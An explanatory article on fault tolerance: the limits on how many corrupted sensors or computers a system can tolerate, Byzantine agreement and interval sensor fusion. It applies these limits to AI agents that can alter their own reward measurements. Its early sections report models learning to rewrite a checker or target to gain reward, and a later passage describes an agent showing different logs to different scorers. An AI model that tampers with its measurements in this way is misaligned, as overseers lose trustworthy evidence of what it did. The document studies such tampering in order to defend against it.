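# How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate, and whether the bounds hold against a trained agent

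## What it means to tolerate f corrupted sensors

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering that studies systems that keep working after some of their parts fail. Much of its theory concerns parts that give false information, such as a gauge that shows the wrong pressure or a computer that sends different answers to different neighbours. The central question is how many parts can do this before the others can no longer establish the truth. Researchers in distributed computing (the study of separate computers that work together) and control theory (the mathematics of steering physical systems such as power grids) have found exact limits.

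The same question arises in training AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Developers train these agents on measurements of how well each task went, and an agent's actions can sometimes alter those measurements. How many measurements can an agent corrupt before the rest are no longer enough to determine what happened?

### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent's internal parameters so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more frequent. The reward is the only information about the outcome that the procedure receives. Software repair is a common case, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup. Developers take an old version of a public code repository and a bug report,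 let the agent edit the code, and then run tests that fail on the old version and pass on a repaired one. The agent can pass by repairing the bug, but it can also pass by deleting tests, writing code that handles only the inputs the tests use, or making the program exit early with a success signal.

The true reward is how much the designers value an outcome, and the observed reward is the number that the training process records for it. Reward hacking means getting a high observed reward without a high true one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both rewards are easy to compute. A language model must combine a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file that holds the problem and the program that checks the answer. The team trained eight models with the checker's verdict as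 the task reward. Two learned to exploit this access, and six got better at the puzzle. By the end of training, one of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed the target to a number it could reach in about 60% of its attempts.

The researchers then had the six resistant models imitate about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before the reward training. About 1.2% of those examples contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now overrode the checker in about 96% of attempts, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never did. These are small models and the researchers planted the loophole, so the percentages don't predict how commercial systems would behave. The results show that training on an observed reward can teach a model to alter its own measurement, and that whether it does depends heavily on the model and its earlier training.

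The model could rewrite the checker, which was the only measurement that counted. Taking several measurements helps only if enough of them stay sound. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) considers how an AI system could manipulate many measurements together, so that the outcome looks good when it isn't. The theory of corrupted sensors gives the number of measurements that must stay sound.

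### Sensors, readers and faults

In this theory, a sensor is anything that returns a reading about the world, such as a thermometer or one test in a software test suite. The reader is the person or program that receives the readings and must work out the truth from them. There are n sensors, of which an opponent may have corrupted at most f. The opponent can make a corrupted sensor return any reading, and can coordinate several corrupted sensors. The other sensors and their readings are called honest. The opponent's reach is the set of sensors it is able to corrupt, whether or not it does. A trusted sensor is one the reader knows is outside that reach. The researchers in the Countdown experiment had a trusted sensor because they also checked each answer against the original problem, which the model could not edit.

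The corresponding term for computers is a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave in any way, including sending conflicting information to different parties. The name goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals of a Byzantine army trying to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. In a fail-stop fault, which is milder, the component halts and the others can detect that it has halted. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) advises designers of life-critical systems to plan for Byzantine faults, because a design that assumes more about how its parts fail may itself fail if the assumption is false.

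A system tolerates f faults if it does its job whenever no more than f of its parts are faulty, whichever parts they are and whatever they do. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, define this for industrial control systems. Under their definition, a method corrects f errors only if it returns the right answer for every true state of the system, every set of f or fewer attacked sensors, and every sequence of false values on those sensors. They assume that the attacker keeps to the same set of sensors over time, and otherwise limit only the number of sensors attacked.

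A tolerance of f faults is a different kind of claim from a failure probability, because it gives no information about how likely it is that more than f parts will fail. Suppose that each of five thermometers independently gives a false reading 1% of the time. Three or more will then be wrong together about once in 100,000 readings. That figure is useful when damp or wear causes the faults, but not when an opponent deliberately corrupts three thermometers. Schneider notes that engineers typically choose f from statistics on how reliable the components are. No such statistics exist for a deliberate opponent, so the choice of f has to rest on an argument about how many sensors the opponent could corrupt. The guarantee holds against a trained agent, whatever it has learned to do, provided that it corrupts no more than f sensors.

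### Five thermometers, then four

Five thermometers hang in a room that is at 20 degrees. Suppose that every honest thermometer shows exactly the true temperature. An opponent corrupts two of the five and sets both to 35, so the reader receives 20, 20, 20, 35 and 35. The reader knows that f is 2 but not which two thermometers are corrupted. It can still tell that the temperature is 20 rather than 35, because at 35 degrees the three readings of 20 would all be false, and the opponent controls only two thermometers. Setting the two corrupted thermometers to different values or choosing a different pair would not help the opponent, because each of the ten possible pairs leaves three honest thermometers that agree.

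This works only if the reader combines the readings in the right way. The rule that turns several readings into one value is called an aggregator. The most familiar aggregator, the average, fails here, giving 26 degrees for the readings above. An opponent who controls one thermometer can shift the average by any amount. For example, four readings of 20 and one of 1,020 average to 220. The average of five readings therefore tolerates no corrupted sensors, while the majority tolerates two.

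Suppose we remove one of the honest thermometers, so that the reader receives 20, 20, 35 and 35, with f still equal to 2. The room could be at 20 degrees with the last two thermometers corrupted, or at 35 degrees with the first two corrupted. Both cases stay within the limit of two and produce the same four readings, so no method, including a coin toss, can guarantee the right answer. More computing power does not help, and neither does another hour of readings if the opponent keeps up the deception.

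This is the two-worlds argument, in which two different truths produce the same readings, so no reader can tell them apart. Computer scientists usually call it an indistinguishability proof, and *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes the key step as showing that some participant sees the same things in two different histories. Fawzi and colleagues prove the converse for physical systems. If no method can correct f errors, there must be two different states that could each produce the same readings with at most f corrupted sensors. When no such pair exists, the reader can in principle find the truth by checking every candidate, discarding each one that would require more than f corrupted sensors to explain the readings, and keeping the one that remains.

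Four thermometers are sometimes enough when two are corrupted. If the opponent sets its two to 35 and 50, the reader receives 20, 20, 35 and 50, and only 20 is compatible with two corrupted sensors. But the bound is about what is guaranteed, and a competent opponent makes its false readings match. Background knowledge can also break a tie. A reader who knows that the room never rises above 25 degrees can dismiss 35, but the opponent could have chosen 22 instead.

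### Detecting, identifying and correcting

The thermometers are direct sensors, meaning each one measures the whole quantity of interest. They report to a single trusted reader, which receives every reading and cannot be corrupted by the opponent. In that setting, two counts cover the main cases.

Detecting corruption means noticing that some reading is false, which takes f + 1 sensors. With only f, the opponent may control all of them and set every one to 35, which looks exactly like honest readings from a room at 35 degrees. With f + 1, at least one sensor is honest and shows the true temperature, so any false reading disagrees with it. The readings are therefore all correct if they match, and otherwise at least one is false, though the reader may not be able to tell which.

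Correcting the reading, meaning recovering the true value, takes 2f + 1 sensors. With 2f, the opponent can corrupt half and produce the four-thermometer tie. With 2f + 1, at least f + 1 honest sensors report the true value, while a false value can appear at most f times, so the reader accepts whichever value appears at least f + 1 times. It doesn't have to wait for all the readings. Schneider describes a client of several replicated computers that stops as soon as f + 1 of them have sent identical answers. For fail-stop faults, he shows that f + 1 replicas are enough, because a component that has not halted is always right. Tolerating false answers therefore takes f more machines than tolerating only halts.

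Identifying means naming the sensors that gave false readings. For direct sensors with exact readings, identifying and correcting are possible with the same number of corrupted sensors. Anyone who knows the temperature can see which thermometers are wrong, and anyone who knows which thermometers are wrong can read the temperature from the others. A corrupted thermometer that happens to show the true temperature goes undetected, but it does no harm while its reading is correct.

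A system that detects errors but cannot correct them may have to stop when it finds one. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, drew on experience with this problem. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built two relay computers with 8,900 relays between them, and early on two or three relays failed per day. The machines checked themselves, so no failure entered the results undetected. But when they ran unattended at night and on weekends, a detected failure often halted the computation. A deliberate opponent makes the problem worse, because it can use one corrupted sensor to set off the alarm as often as it wishes.

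Hamming's remedy was a code, a set of permitted sequences of digits chosen so that any two differ in many places. The number of places where two sequences differ is called the distance between them. If every two permitted sequences are at least f + 1 apart, f errors cannot turn one into another, so the receiver can detect them. If they are at least 2f + 1 apart, a sequence with f errors is still closer to the original than to any other permitted sequence, so the receiver can restore it. The correct readings of five thermometers in a room form such a code. A room at 20 degrees produces five readings of 20, a room at 35 produces five readings of 35, and the distance between the two sequences is five. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, extend this idea to moving systems by treating everything that one sensor reports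 over time as a single symbol of the code.

Hamming also pointed out that a code can give up some correction in return for more detection. The thermometers allow the same exchange, through the number of matching readings that the reader demands before it accepts a value:

| Matching readings required, out of five | Recovers the truth with up to | Accepts no false value with up to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 corrupted | 4 corrupted |
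| 4 | 1 corrupted | 3 corrupted |
| 3 | 2 corrupted | 2 corrupted |

A system that requires k matching readings from n sensors rejects any false value while fewer than k sensors are corrupted, and accepts the true value while at most n − k are. These two tolerances, k − 1 and n − k, add up to n − 1, so raising one means lowering the other or adding a sensor. If an opponent makes three of five thermometers report the same false temperature, a system that requires three matching readings accepts it, and the two correct readings look like outliers.

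A code designer can choose which sequences to use, a freedom that a sensor designer often lacks. Hamming's seven-digit code carries four digits of information and corrects any single error, while sending each of the four digits three times would take twelve. Thermometers in one room can only repeat the same quantity, and in a physical plant the dynamics are fixed in advance, as Fawzi and colleagues observe.

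More sensors are needed when each sees only part of the system. Mishra and colleagues construct a case with five sensors in which corrupting two leaves two possible states that fit the readings. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that a group of computers that must agree among themselves, with no trusted reader to collect their answers, needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f corrupted ones if their messages are unsigned.

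## Why agreement among separate computers needs 3f+1

In the late 1970s SRI International, a research institute in California, was designing a computer called SIFT to control aircraft. SIFT had several processors so that it could keep working after some failed. To act alike, the processors had to synchronise their clocks, use the same value for each sensor, and agree on the results of diagnostic tests. Pease and colleagues, who worked at SRI, report that the designers at first assumed a simple majority vote would handle all three tasks, but gradually realised that it would not.

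### One sensor and several computers

A vote on outputs hides a faulty computer only if the honest computers all produce the same output, and for that they need the same input. If a faulty temperature sensor sends 20 to one computer, 35 to another and 50 to a third, all three computers can work correctly and still calculate three different outputs, none with a majority. Lamport and colleagues point out that connecting the computers to one shared wire doesn't solve this, because a failing sensor can put a borderline signal on the wire that some computers read as 0 and others as 1. Even a working sensor can cause the problem, since two computers that read a clock while it is advancing may get different times.

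Equivocation means sending conflicting messages to different recipients. It can't happen when a single trusted reader collects every reading. With several recipients, the honest ones have to compare what they received, and a corrupted computer can send false reports during the comparison.

Pease and colleagues call the goal of this comparison interactive consistency. Each of n computers holds a private value, such as its clock time or its reading of a sensor. After exchanging messages, each honest computer must have a list of n values, one for every computer, that meets two conditions:

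1. All honest computers have the same list.
2. The entry for each honest computer is the value that this computer really holds.

The entry for a corrupted computer can be anything, as long as it is the same on every honest computer's list. The honest computers don't need to identify the corrupted ones. Once their lists match, they all apply the same aggregator, such as the median, and get the same result.

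The computers can build the list one entry at a time, so it is enough to study one sender that passes a value to the others. Interactive consistency then requires agreement, which means that all honest receivers use the same value, and validity, which means that they use the value the sender sent if the sender is honest. The sender may be a computer or a sensor, and it counts as one of the n.

### Three computers cannot tolerate one corrupted computer

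Take a sender S and two receivers, A and B, any one of which may be corrupted. Suppose A receives 20 from S, while B reports receiving 35 from S. If B is corrupted and S is honest, validity requires A to use 20. But S may instead be corrupted, having sent 20 to A and 35 to B. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must use 20 in both. By the same reasoning, B, which received 35 from S and a report of 20 from A, must use 35. When S is corrupted, the two honest receivers therefore use different values, and agreement fails.

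Lamport and colleagues give this argument but warn readers to be suspicious of it, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument covers only a single exchange of reports, and a cleverer protocol might run for many rounds. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a short proof that covers every protocol.

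Suppose that a working protocol exists. It consists of three programs, one each for S, A and B. Build two machines for each program and link the six in a ring, in the order S, A, B, S′, A′, B′ and back to S. Each machine then has the two kinds of neighbour that its program needs. For example, A has links to an S machine and a B machine. Give S the value 20 and S′ the value 35, and let all six run their programs correctly. Nobody designed the protocol for such a ring, but the programs still run, and the outputs of A and B must meet three constraints:

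- **S and A** receive exactly the messages they would receive in a three-machine system where B is corrupted and simulates the other four machines of the ring. S is honest in that system and holds 20, so by validity A must output 20.
- **A and B** receive the messages they would receive if the sender were corrupted and simulated the other four. Both are honest in that system, so by agreement they must output the same value, and B must output 20.
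- **B and S′** receive the messages they would receive if A were corrupted and simulated the other four. S′ is honest and holds 35, so by validity B must output 35.

B cannot output both 20 and 35, so the protocol cannot exist. Pease and colleagues prove that this holds even with unlimited rounds of messages. The proof relies on one corrupted machine simulating four others, including their reports of what the senders told them. If machines could sign their messages with signatures nobody else could copy, the simulation would fail.

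Lamport and colleagues extended the result for three machines to any larger number. If some protocol let 3f computers tolerate f corrupted ones, three machines could run it by each simulating f of the computers. Corrupting one machine would corrupt at most f simulated computers, which the protocol tolerates, so the honest machines would still reach agreement. But three machines cannot tolerate one corrupted machine, so any protocol of this kind needs at least 3f + 1 computers.

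Receivers of a temperature reading need just as many computers even if they only have to agree to within a degree or so. Lamport and colleagues show this with a commander who sends two lieutenants a time of attack, where the lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of each other. If a protocol achieved this with three parties, the commander could use it to send an exact order, with 1:00 meaning "attack" and 2:00 meaning "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one with 1:50 or later retreats. One with a time in between follows the other's decision, or retreats if the other has not decided either. Because honest lieutenants hold times within ten minutes of each other, one can't choose to attack while the other chooses to retreat. Approximate agreement among three would therefore give exact agreement among three, which is impossible if one of them may be a traitor.

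### Four computers can

With a fourth computer, one more round of messages solves the problem. Lamport and colleagues call this procedure the oral-message algorithm. The sender of an oral message controls its contents completely, so a computer cannot prove what it received from another. The sender S sends its value to A, B and C, and each passes the value it received to the other two. Each then holds three values, one from S and two from reports, and uses the value that appears at least twice. If all three differ, it uses a preset default.

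| Corrupted | What it sends | A holds | B holds | C holds | Honest receivers use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, a relayer | Reports 35 to A and 50 to B, although S sent 20 to everyone | 20, 20, 35 | 20, 20, 50 | (corrupted) | 20 |
| S, the sender | 20 to A, 20 to B, 35 to C | 20, 20, 35 | 20, 20, 35 | 20, 20, 35 | 20 |
| S, the sender | 20 to A, 35 to B, 50 to C | 20, 35, 50 | 20, 35, 50 | 20, 35, 50 | The default |

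When a relayer is corrupted, S is honest, so each honest receiver gets the true value from S and again from the other honest relayer. When S is corrupted, all the relayers are honest, so they end up with the same three values, whatever those are. The algorithm never has to handle both cases at once, because f is 1. If the readings are numbers, receivers can use the median instead of the majority, so 20, 35 and 50 would give 35. The median also helps when a working sensor sends slightly different readings because the quantity it measures is changing. The result then stays within the range of the readings it sent.

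With two corrupted computers, the sender and a relayer can both be corrupted, and the relayer can tell different computers different things about what the sender sent. To prevent this, each computer sends its report by the same algorithm, run among the remaining n − 1 computers with a tolerance of f − 1. Those reports are relayed in the same way until the tolerance reaches zero, which takes f + 1 rounds in total. The last round has (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages, which is 6 for four computers, 120 for seven and 3,024 for ten. For 31 computers, ten of them corrupted, it is about two quadrillion.

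*An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, 1982) gives a method that takes 2f + 3 rounds and whose traffic grows slightly faster than the cube of f. If f + 1 computers report a fact, at least one of them is honest, so the corrupted computers cannot have invented it. If 2f + 1 report it, at least f + 1 of them are honest. Since honest computers send the same report to everybody, a computer that receives 2f + 1 reports can act on the fact, knowing that every other honest computer will also receive at least f + 1.

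Dolev and colleagues also warn that if more than f computers are corrupted, the honest ones may disagree without any sign that something is wrong. They consider this unavoidable because no general method can show whether the sender sent conflicting values or corrupted relayers made up the evidence. An engineer who relies on four computers to tolerate one fault would therefore get no warning if a second computer became faulty.

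In these protocols, every computer can send messages directly to every other. In a network with missing links, some messages have to pass through other computers, which may alter them. Suppose an honest S sends 20 to B over 2f routes that share no intermediate computer. An opponent who controls one computer on each of f routes can change those copies to 35, leaving B with the same kind of tie as in the four-thermometer example. With 2f + 1 separate routes, most copies arrive intact, and B can accept the majority value as if it had come over a direct link. The network therefore needs at least 2f + 1 separate routes between every two computers, as well as 3f + 1 computers in all. With four computers and one fault, no link can be missing. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for incomplete networks needs more links than this, and they refer to a later one by Dolev that needs fewer than theirs.

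### Waiting for replies on a slow network

In the oral-message algorithm, a receiver needs to know when to stop waiting for a message. If there is a known limit on delays, a message that hasn't arrived by then never will, and the receiver can substitute a default. The internet has no such limit. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that in an asynchronous system, where messages can take any length of time, every agreement protocol can run forever without a decision, even if only one computer can fail. The difficulty is that the other computers can't tell a halted computer from a very slow one.

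Real networks are usually somewhere in between, and Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984) made this idea precise in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In a partially synchronous system, either there is a limit on delays but nobody knows what it is, or the limit is known but starts to hold only at some unknown time. Their protocols guarantee safety, meaning that two honest computers never reach different decisions, however long the delays are. They also guarantee liveness, meaning that the computers eventually reach a decision, once the limit has held for long enough.

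The bound of 3f + 1 has a second, simpler derivation when messages can be late. Suppose a computer asks all n members of a group for an answer. Up to f of them may be corrupted and never reply, so it cannot wait for more than n − f replies. But the f missing members may be honest and slow, and all f corrupted members may have replied. In that case, f of the replies may be false and only n − 2f are honest. For the honest replies to outnumber the false ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

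With four computers, a client waits for three replies, and the two honest ones outvote a false one. With three computers, it can wait for only two replies, and one of them may be false.

The same numbers let a group of computers store data consistently. Suppose four computers, at most one of them corrupted, store a file, and an update counts as complete once three have recorded it. Anyone who later consults any three will reach at least two that recorded the update, because there are only four. At least one of those two is honest, so the update can't disappear. A set large enough to act on is called a quorum. In general, with n = 3f + 1 and quorums of 2f + 1, any two quorums share at least f + 1 members, so they share at least one honest member.

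Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a working service on this principle. Their replicas are computers that hold copies of the same data and carry out the same requests. If all honest replicas carry out the requests in the same order, their copies stay identical. One replica, the primary, proposes the order, and the protocol has three phases:

1. The primary gives a client's request a sequence number and announces it to the other replicas.
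2. Each replica that accepts the announcement tells all the others. A replica goes on to the last phase once it has the announcement and 2f matching messages from replicas other than the primary, counting its own if it sent one.
3. Each replica then sends out a commit message, and carries out the request once it has 2f + 1 matching commits and has finished all earlier requests.

A corrupted primary may give two requests the same number and announce one to some replicas and the other to the rest. The two requests cannot both get through the second phase, because each would need the support of 2f + 1 replicas. The two sets of supporters would share an honest replica, and an honest replica never supports two requests with the same number. The commit phase ensures that at least f + 1 honest replicas have recorded the order, so that it survives if the group replaces its primary. As in the replicated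 systems that Schneider describes, the client waits for f + 1 identical replies.

Castro and Liskov found that a file system built this way was only 3% slower on a standard test than an ordinary one on a single computer. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, relied on known delays to be correct. An attacker could slow down honest replicas until the others excluded them as faulty, which is generally easier than taking control of a replica. Castro and Liskov's design depends on timing only for liveness, so a slow network can delay its answers but can't make them conflict.

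The limit of f is reliable only to the extent that replicas fail independently, as Castro and Liskov assume. They suggest that each replica run different software and have a different administrator and password. Adding more copies of the same program or language model does not make their failures independent.

Agreement also does not make the agreed data true. In Castro and Liskov's file system, a corrupted client with permission to write to a shared file can fill it with garbage, and all the honest replicas will store the same garbage.

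### Signed messages

The proof for three machines relied on a corrupted machine making up messages from others. Lamport and colleagues also consider messages with signatures that nobody can forge and anybody can check. Three computers can then reach agreement even if one is corrupted. Suppose S sends A a signed value of 20 and B a signed value of 35. A and B each add their own signature and pass the message on. Both then hold two conflicting values that only S could have signed, which shows that S is corrupted, so both use the default. If S is honest, a corrupted B can withhold the value it received but can't produce a 35 signed by S. Signatures stop a relayer from altering a reading, but a corrupted sensor can still sign a false one.

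With more corrupted computers, a corrupted sender may hold back a second signed value and let one honest computer have it too late to warn the others. The Dolev-Strong protocol prevents this by requiring more signatures on later messages. In round r, a computer accepts a value only if it carries the signatures of r different computers, with the sender's first. The computer then adds its own signature and passes the message on. There are f + 1 rounds, so a value accepted in the last one carries f + 1 signatures. At least one of those belongs to an honest computer, which had already sent the value to everybody. All honest computers therefore end up with the same set of values. If the set has exactly one value, they use it, and otherwise they use the default.

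This protocol tolerates any number of corrupted computers, according to a 2019 post on the blog Decentralized Thoughts. It needs f + 1 rounds and traffic proportional to n²f. Dolev and Strong also proved, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, that no protocol can work in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever information the computers exchange. Signatures also make the network's layout less important. Lamport and colleagues show that, with signatures, honest computers can agree as long as they are connected by paths that pass only through honest computers.

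Tolerating any number of corrupted computers means that the honest ones agree on what one sender sent. If every computer has its own reading, the system may also need to guarantee that when all the honest computers hold the same reading, the group adopts it. Even with signatures, 2f computers cannot guarantee this, because half may hold 20 and half 35, the same tie as with the four thermometers. The smallest number that works is 2f + 1. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives protocols that work with that many computers, and the average number of rounds they take does not grow with the size of the group.

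The kind of signature needed also depends on whether the faults are random or deliberate. Lamport and colleagues note that a simple arithmetical code, with a secret number for each computer, is enough against random malfunctions, because a broken circuit is very unlikely to produce a valid code by chance. Against a deliberate opponent, they say, designing the signature becomes a cryptography problem. The opponent must also be unable to read an honest computer's secret key.

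Late messages take away most of what signatures gain. Dwork and colleagues tabulate the smallest group that can reach agreement when there are f faults. The figures for a known limit on delays come from earlier work, and the others are their own results:

| Kind of fault | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or holds only eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Components may halt | More than f | 2f + 1 |
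| Components may send anything, with signatures | More than f | 3f + 1 |
| Components may send anything, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

A case with three computers shows why signatures stop helping when messages can be delayed. A, B and C each have a reading, and one of them may be corrupted. If A and C hold 20 and B never responds, A has to settle on 20 without hearing from B. If B and C hold 35 and A never responds, B has to settle on 35 without hearing from A. Now suppose C is corrupted and sends a signed 20 to A and a signed 35 to B, while the network delays every message between A and B. A receives what it would if B had failed, so it settles on 20. B receives what it would if A had failed, so it settles on 35. C's two signed statements prove that it is corrupted, but A and B can compare them only after they have decided.

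### Hardware that prevents equivocation

C succeeded because it could send different statements to A and B. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, attribute the 3f + 1 bound to this ability. They note that more than 2f computers are enough if a broadcast channel delivers every message to all of them in the same form.

Most networks have no such channel, but a small piece of trusted hardware in each computer can have a similar effect. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposes a trusted log that a computer can add to but not change. Other computers act on a statement only if it comes with the log's confirmation of its entry number, such as 12. An opponent who has taken over the rest of the computer can put anything in entry 12, but can't show A and B different versions of it.

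MinBFT, a later protocol, needs only a counter. The trusted hardware signs each outgoing message together with a number that goes up by one every time, and receivers process the messages in order and without gaps. A computer that sent two versions of a message would have to give them different numbers, and each receiver would wait until it had both. In *Asynchronous MPC with a Strict Honest Majority Using Non-equivocation*, Backes, Bendun and colleagues (2013) likewise say that signatures and a counter that can only increase are enough to prevent equivocation, and that existing trusted hardware can provide both.

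With 3f + 1 replicas, any two quorums must share at least f + 1 members, so that at least one shared member is honest. If no replica can support two conflicting requests, one shared member is enough, even a corrupted one. The number of replicas needed then falls to 2f + 1, because any two quorums of f + 1 share at least one member. Three computers can therefore tolerate one corrupted computer, with quorums of two.

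Preventing equivocation does not by itself reduce the number of computers needed. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012) proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that without signatures, an asynchronous system still needs more than 3f computers. They also showed how to use non-equivocation and signatures together to convert protocols that tolerate only halting computers into ones that tolerate corrupted computers, without adding computers. A group with both protections therefore needs fewer. Signatures provide transferability, which Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) defines as the property that if one computer can check a proof, any other computer can check it too.

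To see why transferable signatures are needed, suppose that S, A and B can't equivocate but don't have such signatures. S is corrupted and sends 20 to A and nothing to B, which doesn't count as equivocation. A can't wait for B, which might have failed, so it accepts 20. For agreement, B must also accept 20, but its only evidence is A's report. B would have the same evidence if S were honest and had sent 35, its message to B were late, and a corrupted A had made up the 20, so no rule lets B decide correctly in both cases. If A could forward a signed message from S, B could tell the two cases apart.

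Trusted hardware allows a smaller group, but the group's safety then depends on that hardware staying secure. If an opponent extracts the signing key from one computer's counter, that computer can equivocate again. In a group of three with quorums of two, it may be the only member that two quorums share, so it can make the two honest computers accept conflicting requests. A single equivocating computer can't do this in a group of four with quorums of three. Chun and colleagues therefore aim for a trusted part that is small and easy to verify formally.

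### When sensors need 3f+1 and when 2f+1 is enough

When sensors report directly to one trusted reader, 2f + 1 of them are still enough, even if some readings arrive late. The argument about replies doesn't apply here because an honest thermometer measures the temperature itself, whereas an honest replica of a file may not have received the latest update. The reader can wait until f + 1 readings match, which will happen once all the honest readings are in.

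A reader with a deadline may have to act before all the readings arrive. Suppose that two of five thermometers are corrupted and the readings of two honest ones arrive too late. The reader then has one true reading and two false ones, and the false ones win the vote. If up to f sensors are corrupted and up to f honest readings may be late, the reader can count on only n − 2f honest readings from n sensors. These have to outnumber f false ones, so the reader needs at least 3f + 1 sensors. With seven thermometers and f = 2, it has at least three true readings against two false ones.

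When several computers must act on the readings in the same way, the sensors and the computers must be counted separately. Lamport and colleagues say that missile defence, for example, needs redundant radars as well as redundant computers. Three direct sensors and four computers can tolerate one corrupted sensor and one corrupted computer at the same time. The four computers use unsigned messages with a known limit on delays to agree on a value for each sensor, and each then takes the majority of the three agreed values. Adding sensors would not make up for a missing computer, because the remaining three computers could still end up with different lists of values. Sensors count as computers if they have their own processors and must agree among themselves, with no reader. There must then be 3f + 1 of them to tolerate f corrupted ones, unless signatures with known delays or trusted hardware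 reduce the number.

In the Countdown experiment, one training program recorded the reward, so separate computers didn't have to agree on its value. The 3f+1 requirement would matter if several scoring programs on separate machines each read a log that the agent controls and then had to agree on one reward. An agent that could detect which program was reading the log could show each a different version, which is called equivocation. If the programs all score one stored copy that the agent can no longer change, that copy may still contain false entries the agent wrote earlier, but every program will read the same ones.

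## Combining honest readings that disagree because of noise

The counts so far assume that honest sensors give identical readings. Real instruments have small errors, so three honest thermometers in a 20-degree room may show 19.8, 20.1 and 20.3. A reader who waits for f + 1 identical readings would accept none of them. Rounding to whole degrees doesn't fix this, because honest readings of 20.4 and 20.6 become 20 and 21.

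Engineers replace exact voting in two ways. In one, each sensor reports a range of possible values, and the reader looks for points where enough ranges overlap. In the other, each sensor reports a single number, and the reader combines the numbers with a method that extreme readings can't move far, such as the median. Both tolerate corrupted sensors up to a limit, but unlike in exact voting, a corrupted sensor can shift the result even below that limit, because the reader can't tell a slightly false reading from noise.

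### Overlapping intervals

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, represents each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is honest. A thermometer that shows 11 and is accurate to within 1 degree reports [10, 12]. If the reading is a few minutes old, the interval widens by as much as the temperature could have changed since. A corrupted sensor can report any interval. The reader then takes three steps:

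1. It collects the n intervals and fixes f, the largest number that may be corrupted.
2. It finds every point that lies in at least n − f of the intervals.
3. It reports the interval from the lowest of these points to the highest.

The true value lies in every honest interval, and there are at least n − f of those, so step 2 always finds it. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) checked this argument with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

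Suppose the intervals are [8, 12], [11, 13], [10, 12] and [14, 15], with f = 1. The method finds the points that lie in at least three of them. Going up the scale, the number of overlapping intervals reaches three at 11 and drops to one just after 12, so the result is [11, 12]. This is narrower than any of the three intervals that overlap there. The fourth interval doesn't overlap the result, so that sensor must be corrupted. If every interval had zero width, the method would reduce to the exact majority vote.

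Suppose the intervals are [10, 12], [11, 13], [30, 32] and [31, 33], with f = 2. A point now qualifies if it lies in at least two intervals, so the qualifying points run from 11 to 12 and from 31 to 32. The result is [11, 32], although the temperature can't be between 12 and 31. Marzullo fills the gap so that the program using the result always receives a single interval. As in the four-thermometer tie, the answer contains the truth but is too wide to be of much use.

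A wide interval can trigger safety measures unnecessarily. Marzullo discusses a relief valve that must open when the pressure in a vessel exceeds a limit. To avoid an explosion, the valve should open if any point of the interval is above the limit, even though the true pressure may be below it. An opponent who can't make the interval exclude the true value can therefore still set off safety measures by widening it.

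### How wide the result can be

Marzullo's limits on the width depend on the share of sensors that may be corrupted:

| Value of f | Width of the result |
|---|---|
| Less than n/3 | No wider than some honest interval |
| At least n/3 but less than n/2 | No wider than some reported interval, which may be a corrupted one |
| n/2 or more | No limit |

The first two rows follow from counting. The lowest point of the result lies in at least n − f intervals, and so does the highest. Since there are only n intervals, at least n − 2f of them contain both points and so cover the whole result. If f is less than n/2, there is at least one such interval. If f is less than n/3, there are more than f of them, so at least one comes from an honest sensor. The last row follows from the second example, where the opponent could have put its pair of intervals near 1,000 instead of 30.

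Marzullo states a stronger version of the first guarantee, which Rushby repeats, that the result is no wider than the (f + 1)th narrowest honest interval. This fails when the intervals are [19, 20], [20, 21] and two copies of [15, 25], with f = 1 and one of the wide intervals corrupted. The result is [19, 21], which is 2 degrees wide, while the second narrowest honest interval is 1 degree wide. The counting argument supports a bound equal to the width of the (2f + 1)th narrowest, which is 10 degrees here.

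The one-third limit arose earlier because a corrupted computer could tell different recipients different things. Here a corrupted sensor reports one interval to one reader, but a wide interval can overlap two honest readings that disagree. Suppose the temperature is 10, two honest sensors report [8, 10] and [10, 12], and a corrupted one reports [0, 20]. With f = 1, the reader needs points that lie in at least two intervals. The result is [8, 12], twice as wide as either honest interval, because the corrupted interval overlaps the first sensor's at 8 and the second's at 12. Adding a fourth sensor, also honest, that reports [9, 11] raises the requirement to three intervals and shrinks the result to [9, 11].

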